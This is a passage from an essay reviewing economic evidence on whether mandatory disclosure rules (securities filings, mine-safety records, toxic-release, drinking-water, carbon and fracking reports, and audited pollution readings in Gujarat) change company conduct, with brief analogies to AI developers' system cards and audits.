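In both periods, buyers lost nearly a fifth of their money relative to the market in the first year. On these figures, a Massachusetts official who rejected new offerings at random would have left most residents better off. Because the first-year losses were the same with and without the SEC, Stigler concluded that registration had "no important effect on the quality of new securities". The later shares did better in the third and fourth years, but he attributed that gap mainly to companies that sold shares in 1928 and ran into the Depression before they were well established.

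Stigler's conclusion is stronger than his data support. With 84 issues in one group, 47 in the other and such widely spread scores, the first-year difference has a margin of error of about plus or minus 12 points. He guessed that registration might cost as much as 5% of an issue's value, but his data are also consistent with a benefit twice that large.

The fall in the spread of returns is harder to dismiss, and later researchers, including Gregg Jarrell (1981) and Carol Simon (1989), also found it. In their review of this literature, *The Economics of Disclosure and Financial Reporting Regulation*, Leuz and Wysocki (2015) describe two explanations. Supporters of the law argue that buyers with better information get fewer surprises, good or bad. Critics argue that the spread fell because risky securities left the public market. Over the same period, companies shifted from public bond sales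 towards private placements, which are sales to a few large investors outside the registration rules. The shift was strongest among the riskier bonds.

The shift that critics describe, with new companies leaving the public market, can produce a large effect on its own. Suppose half of all offerings come from established companies, whose shares end up 10 points away from what buyers expected, and half from new companies, whose shares miss by 50. The average miss is 30 points. If the new companies all raise money privately instead, the public market's average miss falls to 10, even though nobody has become better at judging shares. Stigler's own figures suggest such a shift. Companies less than three years old made 38 of 53 common share issues in 1923–27, but only 6 of 26 in 1949–54.

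Disclosure rules that push risky companies out of the public market and into private placements may still protect ordinary investors, who rarely have access to those placements. Merit review also keeps risky companies out of the public market, but under disclosure rules they would leave because of the cost of disclosure or what it would expose, without any official refusing them.

Stigler's comparison also had no control group, so anything else that changed between the 1920s and the 1950s could have affected his results. George Benston (1973) looked for a control group on the New York Stock Exchange. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 required regular financial reports from companies with listed shares, but many had already been publishing such information voluntarily. If the required reports gave investors new information, shares in the companies that hadn't published it before should have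 become less risky relative to the others. Leuz and Wysocki report that Benston found little evidence of this. He also found little sign of fraudulent accounts before the Act, and his evidence of widespread voluntary disclosure fits the theory of unravelling.

The weakness of his test is that the Act covered both groups. Companies that had published voluntarily now faced a federal regulator if their reports were false, which may have made those reports more believable. Robert Daines and Charles Jones (2012) found that listed shares became easier to trade after the Acts, relative to shares the Acts did not cover, and that the improvement was often larger for companies that had already been disclosing. If the threat of penalties explains this, Benston's comparison would have missed much of the law's benefit, and that benefit would have come more from the ban on lying than from the duty to publish.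 Leuz and Wysocki caution that the same pattern could mean the Acts did not cause the improvement.

Newer studies offer more support for the 1934 Act. Binz and Graham (2022), in *The Information Content of Corporate Earnings*, examined short periods around companies' earnings announcements and found that the announcements gave investors more information after the Act. The increase was larger for companies that had previously withheld disclosure, and larger where enforcement was stronger. *Financial Reporting Effects of the 1934 Securities Exchange Act* finds that similar companies' accounts also became more alike, and so easier to compare. These results are hard to reconcile with the view that the mandated reports contained nothing new, but they do not show whether investors earned more as a result.

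### The 1964 extension

Congress extended the reporting rules in 1964 to larger companies whose shares traded over the counter, meaning through dealers instead of on an exchange. Listed companies had already been under the rules for thirty years, so researchers could use them as a control group. The mid-1960s were also calmer than the 1930s, when the original laws followed a market collapse and took effect during a depression.

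Michael Greenstone, Paul Oyer and Annette Vissing-Jorgensen (2006) matched the over-the-counter companies that the law affected most with listed companies of similar size and ratio of market value to book value. According to Leuz and Wysocki's summary, the newly covered companies' shares gained far more than the matched companies' shares between when the law was proposed and when it took effect. They gained again in the weeks when investors learned that a company was complying, and stopped outperforming once the rules were in place. The newly covered companies' operating performance also improved. Greenstone and colleagues suggested that disclosure made managers focus more narrowly on shareholders' interests. Allen Ferrell (2007) also found share price gains, as well as lower volatility.

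Robert Battalio and colleagues (2011) doubted these results. They reasoned that if the 1964 law made over-the-counter companies more valuable, companies that moved to the New York Stock Exchange, which already had disclosure rules, should have gained less from the move after the law than before it. They found no significant difference. They attributed this to a dealers' association that had already required most of these companies to send certified accounts to shareholders every year. Leuz and Wysocki respond that the SEC may have enforced its rules more strictly than the association did, but they still want evidence that does not depend on share returns.

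The same rules can be costly for small companies. In 1999, regulators extended them to the OTC Bulletin Board, a market for small companies' shares, by requiring companies to file reports with the SEC to stay. More than 2,600 companies, or 76% of that part of the market, moved to a less regulated one, according to Brian Bushee and Christian Leuz (2005). Companies that had already been filing gained in value and became easier to trade, perhaps because their market's reputation had improved.

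The studies disagree partly because they measure different things. Average returns, the spread of returns, ease of trading and reactions to a new law need not move together, and a rule can help the companies that stay in a market while driving most of the others out. There is also no clean control group for the events of 1933 and 1934. Leuz and Wysocki judge the evidence on investors' gains to be fairly mixed, and add that a higher share price may only mean that outside shareholders have gained at the expense of insiders.

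Even on the favourable reading of the 1964 law, in which managers came to serve shareholders more faithfully, safety could suffer. Such managers will prevent an accident that would cost shareholders more than the precaution, but they may spend less on safety than before if the losses would fall on other people.

The evidence from bank disclosure is more encouraging. American states began requiring disclosure from state-regulated banks at different times, and federally regulated national banks in the same states served as a comparison. João Granja (2014), as described by Leuz and Wysocki, found that state banks failed less often after the requirements began. Bank failures are closer to safety conduct than share returns are, but depositors who read a bank's reports could protect themselves by withdrawing their money.

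### Mine-safety records in financial reports

The study most relevant to safety conduct examines Section 1503 of the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 law on financial regulation. Senator Jay Rockefeller of West Virginia added the section after 29 miners died in the Upper Big Branch mine disaster in his state that April. It requires companies registered with the SEC to include the safety records of their American mines in their quarterly and annual reports. The records cover serious citations (an inspector's written findings that a mine broke a safety rule), proposed fines, deaths and legal actions. Companies must report serious citations even if they are not material to investors. If an inspector orders miners out of an area because of imminent danger, the company must file a separate notice within four business days.

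Almost all of this information was already public. The Mine Safety and Health Administration, the federal agency that inspects mines, had published citations and injuries for each mine on its website since 2000, usually within a day of an inspection. *The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2016) could therefore examine what happens when a company must repeat public information to its investors.

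The researchers identified 151 registered companies that owned mines. They compared citations at 2,726 of these companies' mines with citations at 23,533 mines with other owners, from 2002 to 2013. Because this natural experiment compares changes over time at each mine, a mine that was always dangerous does not distort the result.

After section 1503 took effect, citations per hour of inspection fell by about 11% and injuries by about 13% at the registered companies' mines relative to the others. The registered companies' mines averaged 1.45 serious injuries per 200,000 hours worked, which is roughly a year's work for 100 full-time miners. A 13% fall is about 0.2 injuries per 100 miners a year, or about one fewer serious injury a year at a company with 500 miners.

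Government inspectors write the citations, so a company could not lower the number of citations by reporting less. Christensen and colleagues found that minor citations, which companies did not have to disclose, fell as well. This is evidence against inspectors having gone easier on companies once serious citations had to appear in financial reports, because they would probably then have recorded some serious violations as minor ones. The injury figures depend more on the companies' honesty. The study therefore counted only deaths, permanent disabilities and injuries that kept someone off work for at least a week, which are difficult to hide. Failing to report an injury can also lead to a prison sentence.

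The improvement came with a drop in productivity. Registered companies' coal mines produced 7.1% less coal per hour worked, relative to the others. If a miner earns $25 an hour and produces four tons that sell for $50 each, wages take up 12.5% of revenue, and the drop raises labour costs by about 0.9% of revenue. A company that had only improved its paperwork would have had no reason to mine more slowly. Registered companies also became more likely than the others to close their most dangerous mines.

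A disaster can produce the same pattern without any disclosure rule. Gowrisankaran, He and colleagues (2015), in *Productivity, Safety, and Regulation in Underground Coal Mining*, found that in the second year after a mining disaster, productivity fell by 11% and accident rates by 18% to 80% at mines in the same state. If Upper Big Branch alarmed registered companies more than private owners, an effect of the disaster would appear in the comparison as an effect of section 1503.

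Christensen and colleagues tested this by looking at 2006, when accidents in West Virginia killed 14 miners and Congress passed a safety law covering every mine. Public attention was similar, but the two groups of mines responded alike, and their trends did not diverge between 2000 and section 1503. This makes the rival explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out, because politicians or campaigners may have pressed large listed companies harder in 2010 than in 2006, and other parts of Dodd-Frank also applied to listed companies.

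### Why repeating known facts could matter

Anyone could look up a mine on the agency's website, but finding out who was responsible for it took work. The Jim Bridger coal mine in Wyoming, for example, was listed there under the Bridger Coal Company. PacifiCorp owned two thirds of that company, an energy group owned PacifiCorp, and Warren Buffett's Berkshire Hathaway owned the energy group. After 2010, the mine's citations appeared in Berkshire Hathaway's annual report, where journalists and investors who would never have searched a mining database could come across them.

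Share prices offer some evidence that investors had missed the information before. Before section 1503, the owner's share price hardly moved in the five trading days after the agency posted an imminent-danger order on its website. Once companies also had to file a notice, their shares fell by an average of 0.7% relative to the market over five trading days. For a company worth $10 billion, that is $70 million, or nearly half of the $152 million in fines that the agency imposed on the whole industry in 2011. But the difference between the two periods is only weakly significant, because a gap this large would occur by chance up to one time in ten if the notices had no effect.

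Mutual funds also sold more of their holdings after an order that a company reported to the SEC than after one that appeared only on the website. Funds that advertise socially responsible investment reacted most strongly, but they held only about 0.3% of the average company's shares. Three quarters of the companies never had to file an imminent-danger notice during the study, so if share prices explain the safer mines, many managers must have acted to prevent a fall in their share price.

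Embarrassment may have influenced executives as much as pressure from investors did. Senior executives must certify their company's financial reports, so section 1503 put the safety record in front of them every quarter, in a form easily compared with competitors' records. Christensen and colleagues could not separate the two effects. The distinction matters for policy because executives at private companies, which have no public share price to protect, can also be embarrassed by a poor record. In *Identification and generalizability in accounting research*, a published discussion of the study, Glaeser and Guay (2017) also consider where and when a securities filing spreads information more widely. Olsen and colleagues (2020) are more sceptical. In *Setting Materiality Thresholds for ESG Disclosures*, they conclude from a case study of the mine rule that such mandates are unlikely to achieve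 their goals unless research first establishes which events companies should have to report.

### Investors, miners and inspectors

Securities rules were designed to protect investors, and most people injured in an accident own no shares in the company responsible. Investors' right to sue over false statements, for example, does not help an injured miner. Miners benefited from section 1503 because their injuries also cost shareholders money through fines, closures and lost output, or because investors and executives disliked being associated with the injuries. An accident that mainly harms outsiders may cost shareholders much less, unless the victims can sue successfully.

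The government also regulated the mines directly. It wrote the safety standards, and federal law required at least two inspections a year at surface mines and four at underground mines. Inspectors decided whether a mine had broken the standards and could order miners out of a dangerous area. Section 1503 added publicity to this system, so the estimated 13% fall in injuries is the effect of adding publicity to inspections, not the effect of disclosure without them. Investors were also reading a government inspector's findings. Mine owners who wrote their own safety rules and did their own inspections might have reported no violations, and a system card usually contains the developer's own findings.

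## Evidence from before and after pollution and drinking-water disclosure rules

Environmental disclosure laws provide more direct evidence than securities laws of how disclosure affects safety conduct, because the people at risk are mostly neighbours and customers, and because researchers can sometimes measure pollution without relying on the polluter. The best-known of these laws, which created the Toxics Release Inventory, is one of the hardest to evaluate. Later rules on drinking water, carbon emissions and fracking provide more convincing evidence.

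### How the Toxics Release Inventory works

A plant must report to the inventory if it belongs to a covered industry, employs the equivalent of at least ten full-time workers and handles enough of a listed chemical in a year. The list has more than 800 chemicals and chemical categories, and for most of them the threshold is 25,000 pounds manufactured or processed, or 10,000 pounds used in some other way (Environmental Protection Agency, *Factors to Consider When Using Toxics Release Inventory Data*, 2025). Chemicals that persist in the environment have much lower thresholds, down to a tenth of a gram for dioxins.

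For each chemical, the plant fills in a form showing how much it released, recycled, treated or burned for energy. It sends the forms to EPA and its state by July 1 of the following year. According to EPA's *Basics of TRI Reporting*, the agency posts preliminary figures for every plant in mid-July, checks the data until October and then publishes the full set.

Plants must use good measurements if they have them and otherwise "reasonable estimates", which a senior manager has to certify. Plants often estimate by subtraction. Suppose a plant buys 50,000 pounds of a solvent, calculates that 44,000 pounds ended up in its products and sends 4,000 pounds to a recycler. It then reports that the other 2,000 pounds escaped. If it had overestimated the amount in its products by just over 2%, at 45,000 pounds, it would have reported half the release.

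EPA contacts plants about Toxics Release Inventory (TRI) figures that look wrong. EPA's *2022 TRI National Analysis* (2024) reports that the agency had taken more than 3,500 enforcement actions over the inventory. The inventory doesn't limit releases, but other laws may, for example through a Clean Water Act permit to discharge into a river.

### Why the falling totals prove little

*Regulation and Capitalization of Environmental Amenities* (Bui and Mayer, 2003) notes that releases reported to the Toxics Release Inventory fell by about 40% between 1988 and 1999. Presidential memos of the time credited the inventory for the decline. Reported releases have kept falling since. In 2023, 21,669 plants reported 3.3 billion pounds, which EPA says is 21% less than in 2013.

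These totals have no comparison group. No national record of toxic releases existed before the inventory began, so nobody can check whether releases were already falling.

Other causes explain part of the recent decline. Between 2014 and 2023, electric utilities cut their releases to air and land by 291 million pounds, about a third of the national reduction. Power stations have to report only if they burn coal or oil, so a company that replaces a coal plant with a gas plant no longer has to report for that plant, and it may have switched because gas was cheaper. EPA's *Trends in Releases* attributes the largest part of the decline from 2013 to 2022 to metal mines, which disposed of less waste on land. The agency notes that production levels and the composition of raw materials can change the totals.

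The reporting thresholds can also exaggerate a decline. A plant that uses 10,500 pounds of a solvent one year and 9,900 the next has cut its use by less than 6%, but it no longer has to report, so its reported releases drop to zero.

Bui's *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions* tried to separate the effect of disclosure from that of ordinary regulation at oil refineries. It linked each refinery's reported releases to census data on the plant and used differences between states' rules on toxic chemicals. The results suggest that much of the decline in reported releases may have been a by-product of conventional limits on non-toxic pollutants. Equipment that a refinery installs to meet one limit often captures other substances too.

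### Investors, newspapers and neighbours

Even if the totals prove little, researchers can test whether anybody reacted to them. EPA published the first set in June 1989. In *Pollution as News*, Hamilton (1995) found that journalists were more likely to write about companies with higher figures, and that reporting companies lost an average of $4.1 million each in market value on the day of publication. Investors had evidently learned something, perhaps about future clean-up costs, lawsuits or regulation.

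Konar and Cohen (1997), in *Information As Regulation*, found that the companies whose share prices had fallen furthest later cut their reported emissions more than others in their industries. This is consistent with investor pressure working, but the size of a share-price fall is not random. The companies that surprised investors most may have had an unusually bad year, in which case their emissions would probably have come down anyway, or they may have neglected cheap improvements that others had already made. The companies also supplied the emissions figures, so the reported cuts could reflect either cleaner plants or more optimistic estimates.

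Press coverage offers a somewhat better test, because a plant does not choose how many newspapers are published nearby. Campa (2012), in *Press and Leaks*, used data on 25,523 plants from 1998 to 2009 and found that plants with more newspapers nearby received more coverage of their emissions and reported lower emissions. However, places with many newspapers also differ in other ways, and these emissions figures were self-reported too.

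If neighbours cared about the new information, house prices near heavy polluters should have fallen when it came out and recovered as releases declined. Bui and Mayer tested this in Massachusetts, using price indexes built from repeated sales of the same homes within each ZIP code. They found no significant response to the first reports or to later reductions in releases. They could rule out, with 95% confidence, that even a large reduction raised prices by more than 0.5%, or $1,000 on a $200,000 house. Prices did not respond in areas with high newspaper readership either, and releases did not fall faster in communities that seemed better able to organise against a polluter.

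Bui and Mayer concluded that the public may struggle to understand complex emissions figures. They also pointed out that a factory does not lose money when nearby homes lose value, and may gain if it wants to buy land.

Research on a later expansion of the inventory reached a different result. In 1998, EPA extended the reporting duty to several heavily polluting industries that had been exempt, and it published their first figures in 2000, as Moulton, Sanders and Wentland describe. The economist Nicholas Sanders studied house prices around this change and found that the new data did lead households to revise their beliefs about local pollution. People living beside a power station already knew that it polluted, but not how much. House prices cannot show whether that knowledge made the power stations any cleaner.

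### Annual reports to water customers

Drinking water allows a stronger test. Since a 1996 amendment to the Safe Drinking Water Act, every community water supplier in the United States has had to prepare an annual report listing the contaminants it detected and any federal standards it violated. The first reports came out in 1999 and covered 1998. How a supplier must distribute its report depends on how many people it serves:

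- up to 500: it may simply tell customers that a copy is available on request;
- 501 to 9,999: it must publish the report locally, for example in a newspaper;
- 10,000 or more: it must mail the report to customers;
- 100,000 or more: it must also post the report online.

These cut-offs create a natural experiment. *The Impacts of the "Right to Know"* (Bennear and Olmstead 2008) followed 517 Massachusetts suppliers from 1990 to 2003 and compared those that had to mail their reports with smaller ones that did not. Mailing reduced total violations by 30% to 44% and violations that mattered more for health by 40% to 57%. Before the rule, the larger suppliers broke a standard about once every two years, so the reduction in total violations means about one violation every three years.

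Baker, Bennear and Olmstead (2023), in *Does Information Disclosure Reduce Drinking Water Violations in the United States*, extended the analysis to 46,900 suppliers nationwide from 1990 to 2001. They matched each supplier above a size cut-off with a similar one below it. After the rule began, average yearly health violations per supplier fell by 0.023 among those that had to publish their reports and rose slightly among the matched smaller ones. The estimated effect, which combines both changes, is a reduction of about 0.04 violations a year, or 33% of the publishing suppliers' average of 0.12. The reduction appeared in the first year and lasted until the data ended.

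The national study found an effect similar in size to the earlier study's, but apparently from a different source. Requiring suppliers to mail the report made no reliable difference beyond requiring them to publish it, whereas in Massachusetts mailing seemed to be what mattered. The headline national result is also not fully robust. When Baker and colleagues excluded suppliers serving more than 10,000 people and adjusted for size in their usual way, they could no longer detect a benefit from publishing, so larger suppliers may have produced most of the improvement.

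The two studies also explain the improvement differently. Customers can do little to reduce a water supplier's sales, because the supplier is a local monopoly and people drink only a tiny share of the water they buy. In *Information Disclosure and Drinking Water Quality*, Bennear and Olmstead thought that suppliers feared a political response from customers. They doubted that suppliers had learned anything from writing the reports, because suppliers were already reporting the same violations to the state. By 2023, the researchers thought better internal management was the more likely explanation. Political pressure might be expected to make suppliers' responses vary with their customers' income, race or politics, but the responses had not varied in that way.

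If preparing a report was enough to improve management, the smallest suppliers should also have improved, since they had to prepare reports too, even if few people asked for a copy. The comparison would then have shown little difference. Some form of exposure was therefore probably necessary, though it may not have required many readers. The Environmental Policy Innovation Center's *Poor accessibility of water utilities' consumer confidence reports* describes a review of 268 of these reports in which suppliers of all sizes scored poorly on accessibility. Managers may have worried about how customers would react, even though customers would seldom have reacted.

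The outcome measure in both studies depended partly on the suppliers, who take the water samples. States record the violations and report them to EPA. Federal auditors estimated that states correctly reported 76% of health violations. Missing records would distort the results only if their frequency changed differently for larger and smaller suppliers after 1998.

Suppliers could also avoid violations without cleaning the water. An earlier investigation in Massachusetts, which Bennear helped to carry out, found signs that some suppliers sampled strategically. Under the main rule on bacteria, a large supplier broke the standard if more than 5% of a month's samples tested positive. Three positive samples out of 40 would be 7.5%, but taking 25 more clean samples would lower the figure to 4.6%, within the limit. The 2023 study did not check for this nationally, which would have meant going through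 paper files for tens of thousands of suppliers.

Baker and colleagues did check whether suppliers avoided bacteria violations by adding more chlorine, which kills bacteria but creates by-products that may cause cancer. A supplier could thereby trade a violation that alarms customers for one they barely notice. The researchers found no sign of this, but violations of the by-product standard were so rare that a modest increase would have been hard to detect.

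### Carbon emissions in Britain and the United States

In 2013, the United Kingdom began requiring companies listed on major stock exchanges to disclose their total greenhouse gas emissions in their annual reports. Downar, Ernstberger and colleagues (2021), in *The impact of carbon disclosure mandates on emissions and financial operating performance*, compared these companies with listed companies in other European countries from 2009 to 2018. The British companies cut their emissions by about 8% relative to the others, and their profit margins did not change noticeably. This is plausible because the median company emitted a million tons a year, so cutting 8% would have cost it only €8 million, even at a high cost of €100 a ton.

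The emissions data came from the register of the EU's emissions trading system, not from the new annual reports. Under that system, large industrial sites must hold an allowance for each ton they emit. Accredited outside verifiers check the figures, because a site that understated its emissions would save money. The measurement method also stayed the same before and after 2013, so a change in reporting habits is unlikely to explain the result.

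Anyone could already look up a site's emissions in that register, just as they could look up an American mine's safety record before 2010. The new rule required each company to add up its sites' emissions and report the total to shareholders. More than two thirds of the British companies also gave information to a voluntary disclosure scheme. Downar and colleagues suggest that the mandate completed an unravelling that voluntary disclosure had begun.

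The 8% is harder to interpret for two reasons. British power producers paid an extra charge on their emissions during these years, which gave them a separate reason to cut. The trading system also caps total emissions, so a company that needs fewer allowances can sell them to another company, which may then emit more. Total emissions may therefore have fallen by less than the 8% suggests.

Jouvenot and Krueger (2019), in *Mandatory Corporate Carbon Disclosure*, studied the same law and estimated a reduction of about 16%, twice as large. They relied on voluntary reports and commercial data providers' estimates, and these weaker data may explain part of the gap. They attribute the reduction to pressure from large investors, competitors and other interested groups.

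Since 2010, the US Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program has required most large industrial sites to report their emissions to EPA, which publishes the figures for each site. In *Greenhouse Gas Disclosure and Emissions Benchmarking*, Sorabh Tomar (2023) estimated that sites reduced their emissions by 7.9% after the data became public. The sites reported these emissions themselves. Few had reported any before the programme, so Tomar had to estimate the earlier levels, as Downar and colleagues point out. If those estimates were too high, some of the reduction is not real.

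Tomar attributes the reduction to benchmarking. Cement plant managers could see for the first time how much other cement plants emitted, and those at higher-emitting plants had reason to worry about what future climate laws would cost them. This can work even if no customers or campaigners read the data.

### Moving emissions out of sight

The clearest evidence of companies shifting pollution instead of reducing it comes from the same American programme, which generally covers sites that emit at least 25,000 metric tons a year. *The Real Effects of Mandatory CSR Disclosure on Emissions* (Lavender Yang, Nicholas Muller and Pierre Jinghong Liang, 2021) examines power plants, for which the government already had emissions data from other programmes. Covered plants cut their carbon dioxide emissions per unit of electricity by about 7%, but companies that owned both covered and uncovered plants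 shifted some emissions to the uncovered ones.

An electricity company can easily shift emissions from a plant covered by a disclosure rule to one that isn't, which can make the rule look effective even if total emissions haven't fallen. Suppose a company's covered plant emits 100,000 tons a year and its uncovered plant emits 15,000. By generating a little less power at the first and a little more at the second, it might move 5,000 tons between them. The public would see a 5% reduction, though the company's total would still be 115,000 tons. A researcher who compared the two plants would find an even larger apparent effect, because the uncovered plant's emissions would have risen by a third.

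The British rule was harder to evade in this way because it required company-wide totals. A company could still close its own boiler and buy electricity, which would shift the emissions to the power company, or produce more at sites outside Europe, which Downar and colleagues could not observe. It could also buy carbon-intensive parts instead of making them. *The Effect of Mandatory Carbon Disclosure Along Global Supply Chains* cites an estimate that emissions elsewhere in a company's supply chain, and from the use of its products, average 11.4 times those from its own operations and purchased energy. A small shift between these two categories could easily account for an 8% reduction, although nobody has shown that one did.

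### Fracking and the salt in rivers

Fracking forces water, sand and chemicals into rock at high pressure to release oil and gas, and it brings up large amounts of salty wastewater. From 2010, one American state after another required drillers to disclose which wells they had fracked and which chemicals they had used, though drillers could usually withhold ingredients they considered trade secrets.

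*Internalizing Externalities through Public Pressure* (Pietro Bonetti, Christian Leuz and Giovanna Michelon, 2023) tested how these rules affected rivers and streams. Concentrations of salts typical of fracking wastewater, such as bromide and strontium, fell by 9% to 14% after the rules took effect. Most of the improvement came from cleaner operation rather than less drilling. Drillers polluted less per unit of oil or gas, spilled less and used fewer hazardous chemicals.

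Of these studies, this one offers the best evidence that disclosure changed what companies did. Drillers did not take the water samples, so they could not have lowered the measured salt levels by changing how they filled in forms. The rules also did not require them to report the salt in rivers, so they were not simply improving the number on which the public would judge them. The main doubt is whether other regulation explains the result, because many states were tightening their drilling rules in the same years. The researchers tried to allow for this, but the effects of such rules are hard to separate from those of disclosure when the same legislators adopt both in response to the same public alarm.

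Bonetti and colleagues attribute the improvement to public pressure. Once residents, local newspapers and campaign groups knew which company had drilled each well and what it had injected, they could blame a specific company.

### What the more successful rules have in common

| Rule | Estimated effect | Who produced the outcome data | Legal limits behind the disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mailed water reports, Massachusetts | 30–44% fewer violations | Suppliers took the samples; the state recorded violations | Yes, for about 90 contaminants |
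| Published water reports, nationwide | About 33% fewer health violations | Suppliers took the samples; states recorded violations | Yes, the same limits |
| UK company carbon totals | About 8% lower emissions | Companies, with checks by accredited verifiers | A cap on total emissions and a price for each ton |
| US site-level greenhouse gas reports | 7.9% lower emissions | The sites, with estimates for earlier years | No general limit, but managers feared one |
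| State fracking disclosure | 9–14% lower salt concentrations in rivers | Monitoring independent of the drillers | Yes, rules on drilling and wastewater |

In most of these cases, companies disclosed something countable, such as violations or tons of carbon dioxide. But rules about vaguer matters may be missing from the table because economists can only study effects they can count. There is still good reason to think that counting helps. The benchmarking Tomar describes requires many similar sites that report the same quantity in the same units, and yearly reports let a manager who has fallen behind show progress soon. The Toxics Release Inventory also produces yearly numbers, but a pound of one chemical may be far more dangerous than a pound of another, so it is hard to tell which of two plants is worse.

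A legal limit makes a reported number easier to understand, because most people don't know how much arsenic in their water is too much but do know what it means for a supplier to break the law. When there is a limit, readers of a report can also demand that the company meet it, and a regulator can act if the company ignores them. Bennear and Olmstead describe disclosure as a complement to pollution limits and leave open whether it could replace them. The studies above cannot settle that question, because nearly all of the companies involved already faced limits, prices or the prospect of them.

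Readers also need some leverage over the company, and often need help using it. Residents near a chemical plant can do little with a figure for pounds of chemicals released until somebody works out what it means for their health. The EPA has done some of that work by estimating cancer risks from air pollution, and communities have used its estimates for decades to press polluters to clean up. In August 2026, *The EPA's data on cancer risk from air pollution has gone dark* (Mulkey, 2026) reported that the year's estimates were missing.

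## Experiments and independent measurements that test whether reports are true

Disclosure rules mostly rely on figures that companies produce about themselves, so several researchers have tested such figures against independent measurements.

### Environmental auditors in Gujarat

The most thorough test of this kind took place in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996, a scheme set up by the state's High Court has required highly polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year, sampled the wastewater and chimney gases, and sent the results to the plant and the board.

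The scheme had safeguards on paper. Auditors had to renew their certificates every two years and could not audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and the board could strike off an auditor who filed false reports. But in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the scheme, cost about 40,000 rupees, while plants told them they paid about 24,000 ($480) on average for an audit. At those prices, many auditors could not have taken all the samples.

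The researchers worked with the board to test a different system on 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. They chose about half the plants at random and changed four things for them:

- Each plant had to use an auditor whom the researchers assigned at random.
- Auditors received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund, and nothing from the plant.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to recheck a random 20% of the readings, typically about ten days after the auditor.
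- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the rechecks. The more accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the others earned 40,000 or 35,000.

Late in the second year, the colleges also rechecked plants under the old system, without warning their auditors. The auditors had reported 93% of plants as within the legal limit for dust in chimney gas, 150 milligrams per cubic metre, but the colleges found 59% of plants above it. Auditors had also reported 73% of plants as between 75% and 100% of the limit, while the colleges found 19% in that range.

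The auditors' readings clustered just under the limit, but the colleges' readings did not. Clustering alone would not prove fraud, but if plants had cleaned up exactly as much as the law required, both sets of readings would have clustered there. The colleges also found more very clean plants than the auditors had reported. An auditor trying only to hide violations had no reason to make a clean plant look dirtier, so many auditors had probably skipped the measurement and written down a number that looked safe.

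Across eight air and water pollutants, about 56% of readings at plants under the old system met the limits, but auditors reported that about 85% did. The new system cut these false reports of compliance by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come from choosing better auditors.

Plants responded by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, surveyors measured pollution at plants in both groups, whether or not they had filed an audit. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system. At plants that discharged without further treatment, a reduction of that size would lower one common measure of organic waste in water by about 43 milligrams per litre. The average at those plants was 191, and the legal limit was 30.

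Almost all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limits barely changed. This pattern matches the board's penalties. The board threatened closure or cut off power in fewer than 10% of its actions against plants just over a limit, but in more than 70% of its actions against plants at over ten times the limit. A very dirty plant with an honest auditor therefore had to cut pollution enough to avoid the worst penalties, but not enough to meet the legal limit. The estimate also depends on a few extreme plants. When Duflo and colleagues capped the highest 1% of readings, the reduction fell to about 0.11 standard deviations.

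The four changes were made together, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests that the pay helped, but the researchers did not randomise it separately. Two years was also too short to learn whether the colleges would eventually collude with the auditors they were checking. Most importantly for disclosure laws, the audits went to a regulator that could close a plant, so the experiment provides little evidence about what would have happened if bad publicity had been the only penalty.

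The researchers tentatively estimated the extra cost at $1,300 per plant and the benefit of lower pollution at $7,300. Anyone who proposes audits of AI developers also has to decide who should hire and pay the auditor.

Independent appointment may not be enough by itself. In China, cities do not choose the outside firms that run their air-quality monitors. *Strategic Capture of Monitors*, a 2026 conference paper, finds that air pollution dropped around the time cities signed other contracts with the firms assigned to them. Cities may be able to use such contracts to reward firms for favourable readings. In Gujarat, the rechecks made side payments of this kind riskier for the auditor.

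### How readers interpret silence and complexity

Gujarat's regulator could recheck a suspicious reading, but most readers of a company's report have only the report. The unravelling argument assumes that readers will treat any omission as bad news. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this in a laboratory game. A sender knew a secret number and could reveal it or stay silent, but could not lie. A receiver then guessed the number. Senders did better when the guess was high, and receivers did better when it was accurate.

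In the experiment, senders revealed good news and withheld bad news. How much they withheld depended on how they expected receivers to react, and their expectations were accurate on average. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they received repeated feedback. Shoppers can learn from repeated purchases that unlabelled products tend to be poor, but a reader of a system card may never find out that a test result was missing, or which one.

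A duty to publish would stop senders from staying silent, but they could still make their reports hard to understand. In *Complex Disclosure*, the same economists required senders to report truthfully but let them choose how complicated to make the report. A sender could, in effect, replace the number 4 with a long sum that came to 4. Senders chose complex reports more than half the time, and they profited because receivers made systematic mistakes. The analysis suggests that receivers either did not suspect a motive for the complexity or overestimated their own ability to see through it. No sender had made a false statement, so a rule against misstatements might not have applied.

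Both experiments isolate readers' reactions more cleanly than any study of real companies could, but they cannot show how often companies exploit those reactions. The players also had no journalists, competitors or specialists to warn them when a report left something out.

### Toxic emissions and air monitors

Researchers have checked companies' reports against physical measurements. If the plants near an air monitor all report emitting half as much of a chemical, its concentration at the monitor should usually fall as well. *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (De Marchi and Hamilton, 2006) made this comparison for the Toxics Release Inventory and found that large reported reductions did not always match what EPA's monitors recorded. This is a reason to distrust the inventory's falling totals, but it does not prove that anyone lied, because wind and emissions from other sources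 also affect a monitor's readings. The readings also rarely show which plant was responsible.

De Marchi and Hamilton also looked for unnatural numbers, using a statistical pattern called Benford's law. In many sets of figures that range from very small to very large, about 30% of the numbers begin with a 1 and fewer than 5% begin with a 9. For example, a quantity that grows at a steady rate must double to get from 100 to 200 but grow by only 11% to get from 900 to 1,000, so it spends much longer with a 1 at the front. People who invent numbers tend not to reproduce this pattern. The monitored concentrations followed it, but plants' reports of lead and nitric acid did not.

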